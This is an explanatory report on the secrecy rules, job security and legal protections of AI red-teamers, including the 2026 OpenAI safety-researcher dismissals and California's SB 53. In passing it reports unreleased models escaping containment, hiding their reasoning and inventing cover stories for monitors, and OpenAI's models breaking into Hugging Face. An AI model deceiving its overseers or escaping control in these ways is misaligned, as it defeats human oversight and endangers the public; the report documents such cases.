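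Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now rules out non-disparagement terms that could "impede or discourage" employees, job candidates and former employees "from publicly raising safety concerns". Any non-disparagement clause the company does offer must leave people free to disclose that it exists. This is a strong promise on the subject red-teamers care about most, but it still allows clauses about other matters, such as pay or a manager's conduct, and it leaves the duty of confidentiality in place. Anthropic's board can also change the policy, so a departing tester would be safer with the same wording in their own agreement.

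Less is public about xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, none of which appears to have made a public promise like Anthropic's about exit terms. Their agreements may impose few restrictions, but a tester can find out only by reading them. AIWI recommends checking the employment contract, any NDA, the severance terms and the equity agreement, which might let the company take shares back.

### How much secrecy the arguments justify

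As with system cards, the best reason for secrecy is that publishing a working attack could help people cause harm. Security researchers often give a software company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. Repairing a language model weakens the case for secrecy but does not always remove it, because the same attack may work on other models, and their developers may not have a complete repair.

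Model designs also deserve protection. A competitor or a foreign government could save a lot of money by learning how a company trained its best model, and testers sometimes see this information. But few safety complaints require disclosing it. A former employee doesn't have to reveal a model's size to explain that the company released it before its tests were finished.

Candid reports are a harder case because testers may write more bluntly if they don't expect their words to become public. A company that fears lawsuits may also avoid looking for faults unless legal privilege protects what it finds. But privilege also lets the company keep a damning report private and leave the fault in place. Protecting only drafts and testers' names would preserve most of the candour without hiding the final result.

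This does little to justify a ban on criticism, because the confidentiality agreement already protects the secrets. The non-disparagement clause adds only a restriction on opinions and public facts. Companies can still defend such clauses in severance deals, where both sides may want to settle a dispute for good and a mutual promise also protects the employee's reputation. That defence is reasonable when the dispute is about a bonus, but much less so when the departing employee knows about dangers to the public, or when the company offers in exchange something the employee has already earned.

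Keeping the clause itself secret is even harder to defend. Several people on the list of former OpenAI staff had gone on to assess or regulate AI companies, some of them in government. One commenter objected that people in such jobs avoid criticising companies anyway, to look neutral. That is probably true, but the public can allow for a conflict of interest only if it knows the conflict exists.

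The following examples are invented, but they are the kind of statement a former tester might want to make.

| Statement | Harm from publishing it | Restriction that the harm supports |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prompts that produced weapons advice | Criminals could copy them | Secrecy until a repair works, and perhaps longer |
| Details of how the company trained the model | Rivals or hostile states could copy them | Long-term secrecy |
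| A colleague's blunt remarks in a draft report | Testers might become less candid | Protection for drafts and names |
| "The model failed a weapons test a week before launch" | Attackers would learn that a weakness existed | A short delay for repairs |
| "We had four days and asked for thirty" | Embarrassment for the company | None |
| "I think the company is reckless" | Embarrassment for the company | None |

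A typical confidentiality agreement could cover the first five of these, and a non-disparagement clause could cover the last. The disagreement is mostly about the fourth and fifth, which are the most useful to the public but which a company can plausibly argue describe confidential work.

Anthropic's treatment of outside reviewers suggests that a narrower duty of secrecy is practical. Its policy lets them read its Risk Reports with almost nothing removed. They may not disclose certain information, such as national security matters or the model's architecture, cost or size, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Anthropic also promises to mark every redaction in the public version and, where it can, to explain it briefly. It calls the arrangement an experiment and requires it only for some reports on highly capable models.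 Still, a company that can trust outside reviewers to discuss safety without revealing trade secrets could trust its own red-teamers to do the same.

Most outside testers have much stricter terms. Pendse and colleagues report that NDAs typically cover the attacks and weaknesses red-teamers discover, whoever employs them. Contractors have less job security than in-house staff, because a contractor who breaks an NDA may lose the next project without any formal dismissal.

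Companies have sometimes cited secrecy to oppose proposals that threatened few secrets. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies only to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which The Information does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

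### What staff say instead

People often speak to reporters on condition of anonymity. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release such models. Several staff thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

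That is a serious warning, and the number of sources makes it unlikely that Axios found only one or two disgruntled people. It is also nearly impossible to check, because the article does not specify which model escaped which restriction, how often it happened or how many of the sources had seen a test themselves. Some of them worked outside the companies. One researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which anyone could argue without having worked at an AI company.

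The vagueness of these accusations protects the sources. An NDA still applies when an employee speaks anonymously, and details can identify the speaker, as they can in an anonymous internal report. The companies also benefit, because they can answer a general accusation with a general reassurance, from which outsiders can't tell whether the employees were right. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

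Former employees can speak more openly, at least about general dangers. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned under his own name that AI could become too powerful for people to control. He was due to testify before the New York City Council the following month, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). His case fits Anthropic's promise not to restrict safety criticism. But such a warning need not contain confidential information, so his case is weak evidence of how the company would respond if a former red-teamer described a failed test.

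Nolan concluded in October 2026 that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, since outside researchers found the posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki. But it is nearly true for incidents that leave no trace outside the company, which must include most of what red-teamers find.

Contracts only partly explain why researchers stay silent about AI companies. The commenter from METR thought that the companies also discouraged criticism informally, for example by losing interest in joint research or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. Many researchers also prefer to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

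Secrecy also affects testers' private lives. Someone who has spent the day getting a model to describe child abuse may be unable to tell a partner why they are upset, or to ask a friend at another company how they cope. Many content moderators also sign NDAs, and Pendse and colleagues describe moderators who got little recognition and came to feel that being able to do the work meant something was wrong with them. The researchers believe red-teamers face the same danger, and that some could lose their income if they talk openly about it.

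As a remedy, Pendse and colleagues propose that testers from different companies meet to discuss how the work feels without revealing what they found. They think NDAs may not cover emotional experiences, but they cite no contract or court decision that would settle the matter. A tester could probably say that a week of violent images had given them nightmares, as long as they left out the model and the method. Pendse and colleagues also suggest using an independent messaging service, but OpenAI's policy lists the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as a breach of security. A support group would be safer with the employer's written permission, although some testers will not want their employer to know they need one.

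## Job security and dismissal

In the United States, an employer can dismiss a salaried red-teamer almost as abruptly as a vendor can drop a contractor, although Gillespie and colleagues say in-house red-teamers have the job security of full employment. Salaried testers earn more than most outsourced testers and usually get better treatment when their jobs are cut. AI developers don't routinely publish dismissal or turnover rates for their red teams, so a comparison has to rely on advertised pay, employment law and news about workers in similar jobs.

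### Pay, benefits and notice

The table shows typical American terms, though individual contracts can be better or worse.

| | In-house red-teamer | Employee of a testing vendor | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Salary, often with equity | Wage or salary, rarely with equity in the developer | Fee by the hour or task |
| Health insurance | Usually through the employer | Larger vendors usually offer it to full-time staff | Buys their own |
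| Legal right to notice of an individual dismissal | Usually none | Usually none | Whatever the contract provides, often nothing |
| Unemployment benefit | Usually, unless they resign or commit misconduct | Usually, on the same conditions | Usually none |
| How the work ends | Dismissal, layoff or reorganisation | The same, or the vendor loses its client | The project ends or the tasks stop arriving |

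In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied Google with people to rate its AI's answers, paid its most qualified raters $28 to $32 an hour. Anthropic's 2026 advertisement for a Safeguards red-teamer offered at least $320,000 a year, or about $154 an hour over a standard working year, before any equity. Outsourcing doesn't explain the whole gap, because rating answers usually takes less specialised skill than inventing attacks. But the higher salary lets an in-house tester build up savings, and some engineers in Widder and colleagues' study said savings had made it easier to object.

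American law seldom requires notice for a single dismissal. The federal WARN Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, generally one that affects at least 500 people at a site, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of its staff. California's version covers layoffs of 50 or more people, whatever their share of the staff. A company could close a ten-person red team without triggering either law.

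Large developers sometimes offer more than the law requires. When Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, it kept the employees on the payroll for about a month and offered 16 weeks of severance pay, plus two weeks for each year of service. In August 2025, GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters without warning, according to Wired. Neither group consisted of red-teamers, but the contrast suggests that an in-house job mainly provides better terms on dismissal.

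In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 people who labelled data for its Grok chatbot. Although they worked directly for xAI, the company cut off their access to its systems the same day and promised to pay them only until their contracts ended or until 30 November. The job security that Gillespie and colleagues describe may therefore come more from being a well-paid specialist than from working directly for the developer.

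Protection against dismissal also depends on where a red-teamer works. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, most employees are entitled to notice, and those with two years' service can challenge an unfair dismissal. From January 2027, six months' service will be enough.

### How an in-house job ends

A manager can dismiss an at-will employee without proving misconduct. Red-teamers are also easy to accuse of breaking a rule, because their ordinary work involves restricted data, methods for defeating safeguards and sometimes conversations with outside evaluators. An investigator who reads enough of their messages may well find a real breach, but it is much harder to establish whether the company would have dismissed anyone else for it.

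A company can lay off employees without accusing them of anything. Microsoft cut roughly 15,000 jobs in 2025, but the totals it announced did not show whether its AI Red Team lost anyone. Red teams bring in little revenue directly, which makes them vulnerable when a company wants to save money, but developers need testers to meet commitments such as the EU's code of practice.

Companies also disband safety teams without dismissing the members. In 2024 Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern in which executives first support a safety or ethics team, then lose interest under commercial pressure and cut its funding. Some members protest in public. The company then breaks up the team and says its work is everyone's responsibility. The examples came from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and they are too few to show how common the pattern is.

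OpenAI also dissolved one of its most prominent safety teams in 2024, as the South China Morning Post noted in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. In February 2026 it broke up its small Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other work, and it reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team the same year.

Reassigned employees keep their salaries but may lose their influence. A red-teamer who moves to an ordinary product team, for example, still has a secure job but may no longer test anything dangerous. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who was alarmed when OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who had led its work on catastrophic risks. The former employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion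 and may be unfair to his colleagues.

Losing the job is worse for a tester whose right to stay in the country depends on it. A dismissed worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the United States. Even a tester with a year's savings may therefore have only two months to find work, in a field with few employers. The number of in-house testers who face this risk is hard to estimate because federal data on visa applications list only employers and job titles, and red-teamers can't be identified from a title such as "research engineer".

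### Automated red-teaming

Automation probably threatens outsourced testers first, because vendors do much of the repetitive work that software does well. Wired saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using its raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically. In-house jobs are also at risk. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told employees that automated checks had replaced much of the manual review. The organisation's staff checked products for privacy and other legal problems rather than attacking models.

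Software has also begun to do some of the creative work. In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker it had trained to hijack the AI agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker learned from its successes and failures, and found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in reports from outsiders. Such attacks suit automation because a computer can check whether they worked. People are harder to replace at judging whether an answer is harmful or noticing a danger nobody has listed, though models are improving at these tasks too.

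Anthropic was still recruiting specialist red-teamers in 2026, at salaries that suggest it valued them highly. Job advertisements can't show whether the teams are growing, since companies also advertise to replace people who leave. In-house testers who build and direct automated testing tools probably have the safest jobs.

Automation also reduces the number of employees who might resign in protest, write to a regulator or ask why the system card omits a finding. If one engineer supervises tests that used to take ten people, the company has nine fewer potential critics and can more easily work out who complained.

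### The dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026

The best-documented recent dismissals of AI safety staff are those of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who lost their jobs at OpenAI around 1 October 2026. Balesni's work was close to red-teaming, as he evaluated models for hidden or harmful aims, but no published account describes any of the three as a red-teamer.

Korbak and Balesni both studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Korbak had also investigated why monitorability had declined in OpenAI's Astra models. He was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as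 a programme manager on the safety team. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

On 1 September The Information published an article about an unusual design behind Astra, which reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. The company had other reasons to be nervous, as police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives held sensitive meetings.

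In September, OpenAI's security team reportedly called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically after a set time. Constantin reports that OpenAI found automatic deletion turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. According to *Free Press Journal*, only "some" of the three had chats with an outside researcher.

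The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Sinkewicz's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak later wrote that the head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard had taken his badge and walked him out of the building.

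On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They defended their conduct and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to let safety staff speak openly with one another and with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

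OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In a memo the company circulated internally, an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

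On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and sought a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin counts 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

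By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have replied publicly, and the three did not appear to have sued. OpenAI may have replied privately, and people often negotiate for months before they sue. The company did not have to answer, because a letter from individual members of Congress isn't a subpoena. Representative Casar's office had already published a response calling OpenAI's reply to his August letter on the Hugging Face incident "insufficient", partly because the company had not released the logs he requested.

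### The two accounts

OpenAI has given its account in short statements and comments to reporters, some of which appear in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers have given more detail in their letter and in posts on X. Press reports, rather than OpenAI's public statements, describe what the company suspected about Signal and the Astra article.

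| Point | OpenAI's side | The researchers' side | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of clear policies | They followed the working norms of the time, and Balesni calls the firings "pretextual" | Which rules the company applied to each person |
| Contact with METR | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, yet he was told that the way he did it was the reason | What he said or did that the company objected to |
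| Signal chats | The company reportedly suspected that they had passed on model designs | They deny sharing confidential information with outsiders | What the chats contained |
| Astra article | The company reportedly suspected a leak | They were not the source and do not know who was | Who the source was |
| Balesni's work with other companies | No public details | He removed sensitive details before sharing materials, and kept his managers informed | Whether the managers approved what he shared |
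| An executive's email | No public details | Wang had access for recruiting, asked for its removal, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Whether the company's records confirm this |
| Safety concerns | They played no part in the decision | The company punished them for outspokenness or for working with outsiders | How it treated similar breaches by other staff |

Some facts are undisputed. OpenAI dismissed all three, and it had made Korbak the technical contact for METR. It brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident and let researchers from METR and Redwood examine internal records, so contact with people at either organisation was not suspicious in itself. Wang acknowledges opening a sensitive email, and Balesni acknowledges sharing edited materials. The two sides disagree about what the rules were, whether the three broke them and why OpenAI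 fired them.

Whether the dismissals were fair depends largely on how far everyday practice differed from the written rules. OpenAI refers to clear policies, while the three refer to the norms of the time and add that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Both could be right if a written rule forbade something that staff did openly with their managers' knowledge. The dismissals would then follow the written rules but still be unfair, especially if colleagues had kept their jobs after doing the same thing.

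According to the internal memo, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including one to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This agreement weakened OpenAI's own position, because there would be little need for that recommendation if the existing rules were already clear.

The researchers' account also has gaps, as their letter does not mention Signal, Greenblatt or the reported phone inspection. They deny sharing confidential information, but they and OpenAI may disagree about what is confidential. For example, an expert might still be able to guess a model's design from a document even after the model's technical details are removed.

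The disappearing messages prove little, because many people use the setting to protect their privacy, including people whose work makes them targets for hackers. But OpenAI's policy on raising concerns treats unauthorised communication channels as a security breach, so using Signal for work might have broken a rule even if the messages were harmless. The deletions also make it harder for either OpenAI or the researchers to show whether secrets left the company.

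About a month after METR published its findings, OpenAI dismissed two people who had worked on the investigation of an embarrassing incident at the company. The timing looks bad for OpenAI. However, people who deal with outside investigators every day have more chances to share something they shouldn't, so we would expect them to be among those dismissed whether OpenAI was punishing openness or enforcing its rules.

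OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons. Korbak wrote that he received nothing in writing. METR declined to comment to NPR. Employers often keep quiet to protect an employee's privacy or prepare for a lawsuit, and a company hunting for a leak may not want to reveal its evidence. But OpenAI publicly accused three named people of breaking its trust without giving outsiders any way to check the accusation. It could have said what kind of rule each was accused of breaking without revealing a secret.

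OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Aschenbrenner had also sent the board a memo about weak security. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his later claim that the company told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him a warning. The two cases raise the suspicion that OpenAI enforces its secrecy rules more strictly against internal critics. Testing this would require records of employees who broke the same rules without criticising the company.

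Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether the dismissals were justified, but it is fair to criticize OpenAI for leaving safety staff unsure how they could work with the evaluators it had invited.

### How a dismissal discourages the people who stay

Even a justified dismissal can frighten employees who have done nothing wrong. The employer may have seen chat records and access logs, while colleagues know only that someone who talked to outside evaluators no longer works there. If nobody explains which act broke the rules, cautious employees will also avoid acts that are allowed. In-house red-teamers may be especially cautious because they handle the same kind of sensitive information.

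Suppose a tester would lose $1 million in unvested equity if dismissed, and thinks speaking frankly with an outside evaluator carries a 1% risk of dismissal. The expected loss is $10,000. If a colleague's dismissal raises the perceived risk to 5%, the expected loss rises to $50,000, even if the company's rules have not changed. Most of the benefit of the conversation still goes to other people.

Some discouragement from sharing information is useful, because a company needs its staff to hesitate before sending a model's design to a friend. It does harm when staff also stop giving evaluators the information they need, or stop reporting faults to their own managers. The company could limit this harm by publishing examples of permitted contact, naming someone who can quickly approve doubtful cases, and promising not to punish anyone who follows that person's advice.

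Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals and the rumours that followed had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They may well be right, since they had worked with these people, but they were also defending their own reputations and gave no figures. Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings exposed the danger of self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he probably hears more from frightened employees than from contented ones.

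Better evidence would come from comparing staff behaviour before and after 1 October. OpenAI could count how many concerns its safety staff raised each month, how many were anonymous, and how often staff contacted approved evaluators. A sharp fall in named reports alongside a rise in anonymous ones would suggest that staff were afraid. A fall in all reports would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the summer and may have had fewer problems. Comparing the figures with those of a developer that had not dismissed anyone would help separate the effects of the firings from changes across the industry.

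An anonymous survey would be quicker, provided an outside body ran it and kept the answers from OpenAI. That body could ask staff whether they had dropped a specific concern or cancelled a conversation since the dismissals, because a general question about morale would reveal much less. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed an open letter calling for a slower pace of development, which provides a rough baseline. If far fewer signed a similar letter now, that would be consistent with a chilling effect, though some might have changed their minds.

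One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut ties with METR, but on 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with employees, so the assessors may get some idea of how freely staff speak, but their presence alone doesn't show that employees feel safe talking to them.

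### Resignation in protest

Employees who cannot change a decision or speak freely about it can still resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was not described as a red-teamer, and his complaint was about the whole industry rather than a particular test. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision.

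Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, as did Senator Bernie Sanders, who said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Few resignations or internal memos get such a response. Coxon spoke when the break-ins by both companies' models were already in the news, and a tester who left over one disputed report in a quieter month might attract no attention.

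Resignation avoids some of the problems in the OpenAI case. Someone who leaves openly can explain their reasons before the company gives its own version, and nobody has to decide whether the stated reason for a dismissal was genuine. Resigning can also remove some restrictions. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who left OpenAI in 2024, cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons.

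The financial cost of resigning varies widely. Employees who resign normally keep vested equity but lose unvested equity, their salary and usually their employer's contribution to health insurance. They often can't claim unemployment benefit, and those on work visas face the same short deadline as dismissed employees. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, which gave staff more reason to wait for their shares to vest. A listing could later make leaving easier for staff who can sell shares they already own. The amount Coxon gave up does not appear to be public.

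Red-teamers who leave also lose access to the evidence. They can no longer test unreleased models, check whether a fix worked or read draft system cards. Their knowledge soon goes out of date because developers replace their models every few months, and confidentiality obligations may still stop them from describing the tests they ran.

Red-teamers who resign may also leave behind a team less willing to criticise. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which then loses the members most likely to demand improvements. A company can replace a red-teamer who resigned over rushed tests with someone who accepts the schedule. Replacing several specialists who left together would be harder, but each would have to give up a well-paid job without knowing whether the others would follow.

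## What the law lets an employee disclose

A red-teamer who is overruled inside the company can take the finding to someone outside it, but the law protects only some of these disclosures. Whistleblower laws differ in which workers they protect, what information they cover, who may receive it, and what the worker can win if the employer retaliates. The worker, the information and the recipient must all qualify, so an accurate warning about a serious danger may not be protected if it goes to the wrong person.

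Suppose a salaried red-teamer in San Francisco finds, ten days before launch, that a new model gives a beginner working instructions for a known biological weapon. She asks for a delay. Executives keep the launch date because they think a filter on the finished product is enough protection, although she has already bypassed it twice. She has signed the usual confidentiality agreement and wants to keep her job.

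### Who counts under California's SB 53

The law closest to an in-house red-teamer's situation is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

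It isn't always obvious which companies these are. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, found in January 2026 that only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and that only OpenAI was known to be a large one. That count is nearly a year old, and Anthropic has published a framework for complying with the law, which suggests that it expects to be covered. Companies seldom reveal how much computing power they used, so a tester at a smaller developer may have to guess whether their employer is one of them.

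SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and this causes injury, death or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
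- The developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The red-teamer in the example very probably qualifies, because testing for weapons advice is a way of assessing such a risk. A full-time colleague who tests only for sexist pictures has a weaker case, because sexism in an image generator, however severe, is not a critical safety incident.

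The definition is less clear about a product engineer who red-teams part time. LawAI thinks it could cover a substantial share of a company's staff, including anyone who works on information security, or only the few people formally in charge of catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide. An engineer whose manager assigned her the weapons tests could argue that she was responsible for them, even if they took up only one afternoon a week. Someone like Shane Jones, who tested Microsoft's image generator on his own initiative, would struggle to make that argument.

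California's whistleblower rules cover employees, so contractors generally don't qualify. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are an employee. A vendor's salaried tester is an employee of the vendor, but SB 53's restrictions apply to the developer. The testers with the least secure jobs therefore get the least protection. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments to the bill narrowed the group of people it protects.

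### What she may report under SB 53, and to whom

A covered employee may report a violation of the act's transparency rules. She may also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but doesn't have to be right.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

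The biological weapon in the example fits the first of these. The company's best reply would be that anyone can already find the instructions online, because the act excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. She would need to explain what the model adds, for instance that it corrects a beginner's mistakes, and it would help to have tested this beforehand.

LawAI objects that the threshold implies a risk of 49 deaths isn't bad enough to report. It also points out that the single-incident rule could exclude a model that kills hundreds of people in separate incidents, and that an attack directed by a human criminal doesn't count, however large. A tester ten days from a launch can't calculate expected deaths with any confidence, and if she misjudges whether a risk meets the threshold, she could lose both her legal protection and her job.

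Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct it. She may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The list doesn't include journalists, outside evaluators or state legislators. It also leaves out the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. An employee who reports to that office has to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

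Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the employee on the investigation every month and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except any whom the employee accuses. The channel is useful for a slow problem, but in the example the model could be on sale for nearly three weeks before the first update is due.

An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that the danger exists, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI points out that someone who uses the channel correctly to make an honest but poorly supported report, and whose identity then comes out, could have no retaliation claim under this part of the law.

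### What she could win

If a company dismissed a red-teamer after she made a protected report, she could sue. She would have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This shift in the burden of proof helps employees because the employer usually holds the records of its reasons.

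Retaliation is hard to prove, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and a worker whose only evidence is suspicious timing usually can't prove much.

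SB 53 also allows a judge to grant temporary relief before trial. The judge must consider how the company's conduct would discourage other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A plaintiff who wins can recover legal fees. State fines are less of a threat, because California can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks the act's other rules.

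None of these remedies delays the launch, so the tester could do everything correctly and keep her job, and the model could still go on sale as planned. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticises the law for relying on a loosely defined group of employees, who may risk their careers, to report specific and substantial dangers. Developers must report certain incidents after they happen, but the act doesn't oblige them to report such a danger beforehand. It does require them to tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices at work or in writing every year, so a covered red-teamer at OpenAI should know that the law exists.

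### Whether anyone has used it

SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on the law's first year, treats its implementation as unfinished. No employee appears to have publicly sued under the law's whistleblower section. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law, so employees may have made some that outsiders don't know about. The Attorney General must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, which will give the first real indication of how much employees use the law.

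In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model had not shown that it could act autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. The watchdog could only argue about the wording of published documents, but an employee who had seen the test results could have told the Attorney General whether they supported the company's conclusion.

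SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which can exclude serious break-ins. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

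California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has pursued OpenAI anyway. His office served the company with a subpoena in September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and announced a lawsuit against it in November (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A red-teamer's evidence could support or undermine such a claim.

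Congress could still override California's SB 53. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September. Both would override state AI laws, but neither appears to have passed. California's general whistleblower law covers every industry, so it would probably survive such a bill.

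### California's general law

That general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee, so the part-time tester doesn't need to prove that she is responsible for anything. But she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken a state or federal law or regulation. She may report the suspected violation to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager with authority over her, or to an employee with authority to investigate or correct it. She may also give evidence to a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

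In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report can be legally protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. This helps testers whose concerns were overruled, because their managers will often have heard those concerns already.

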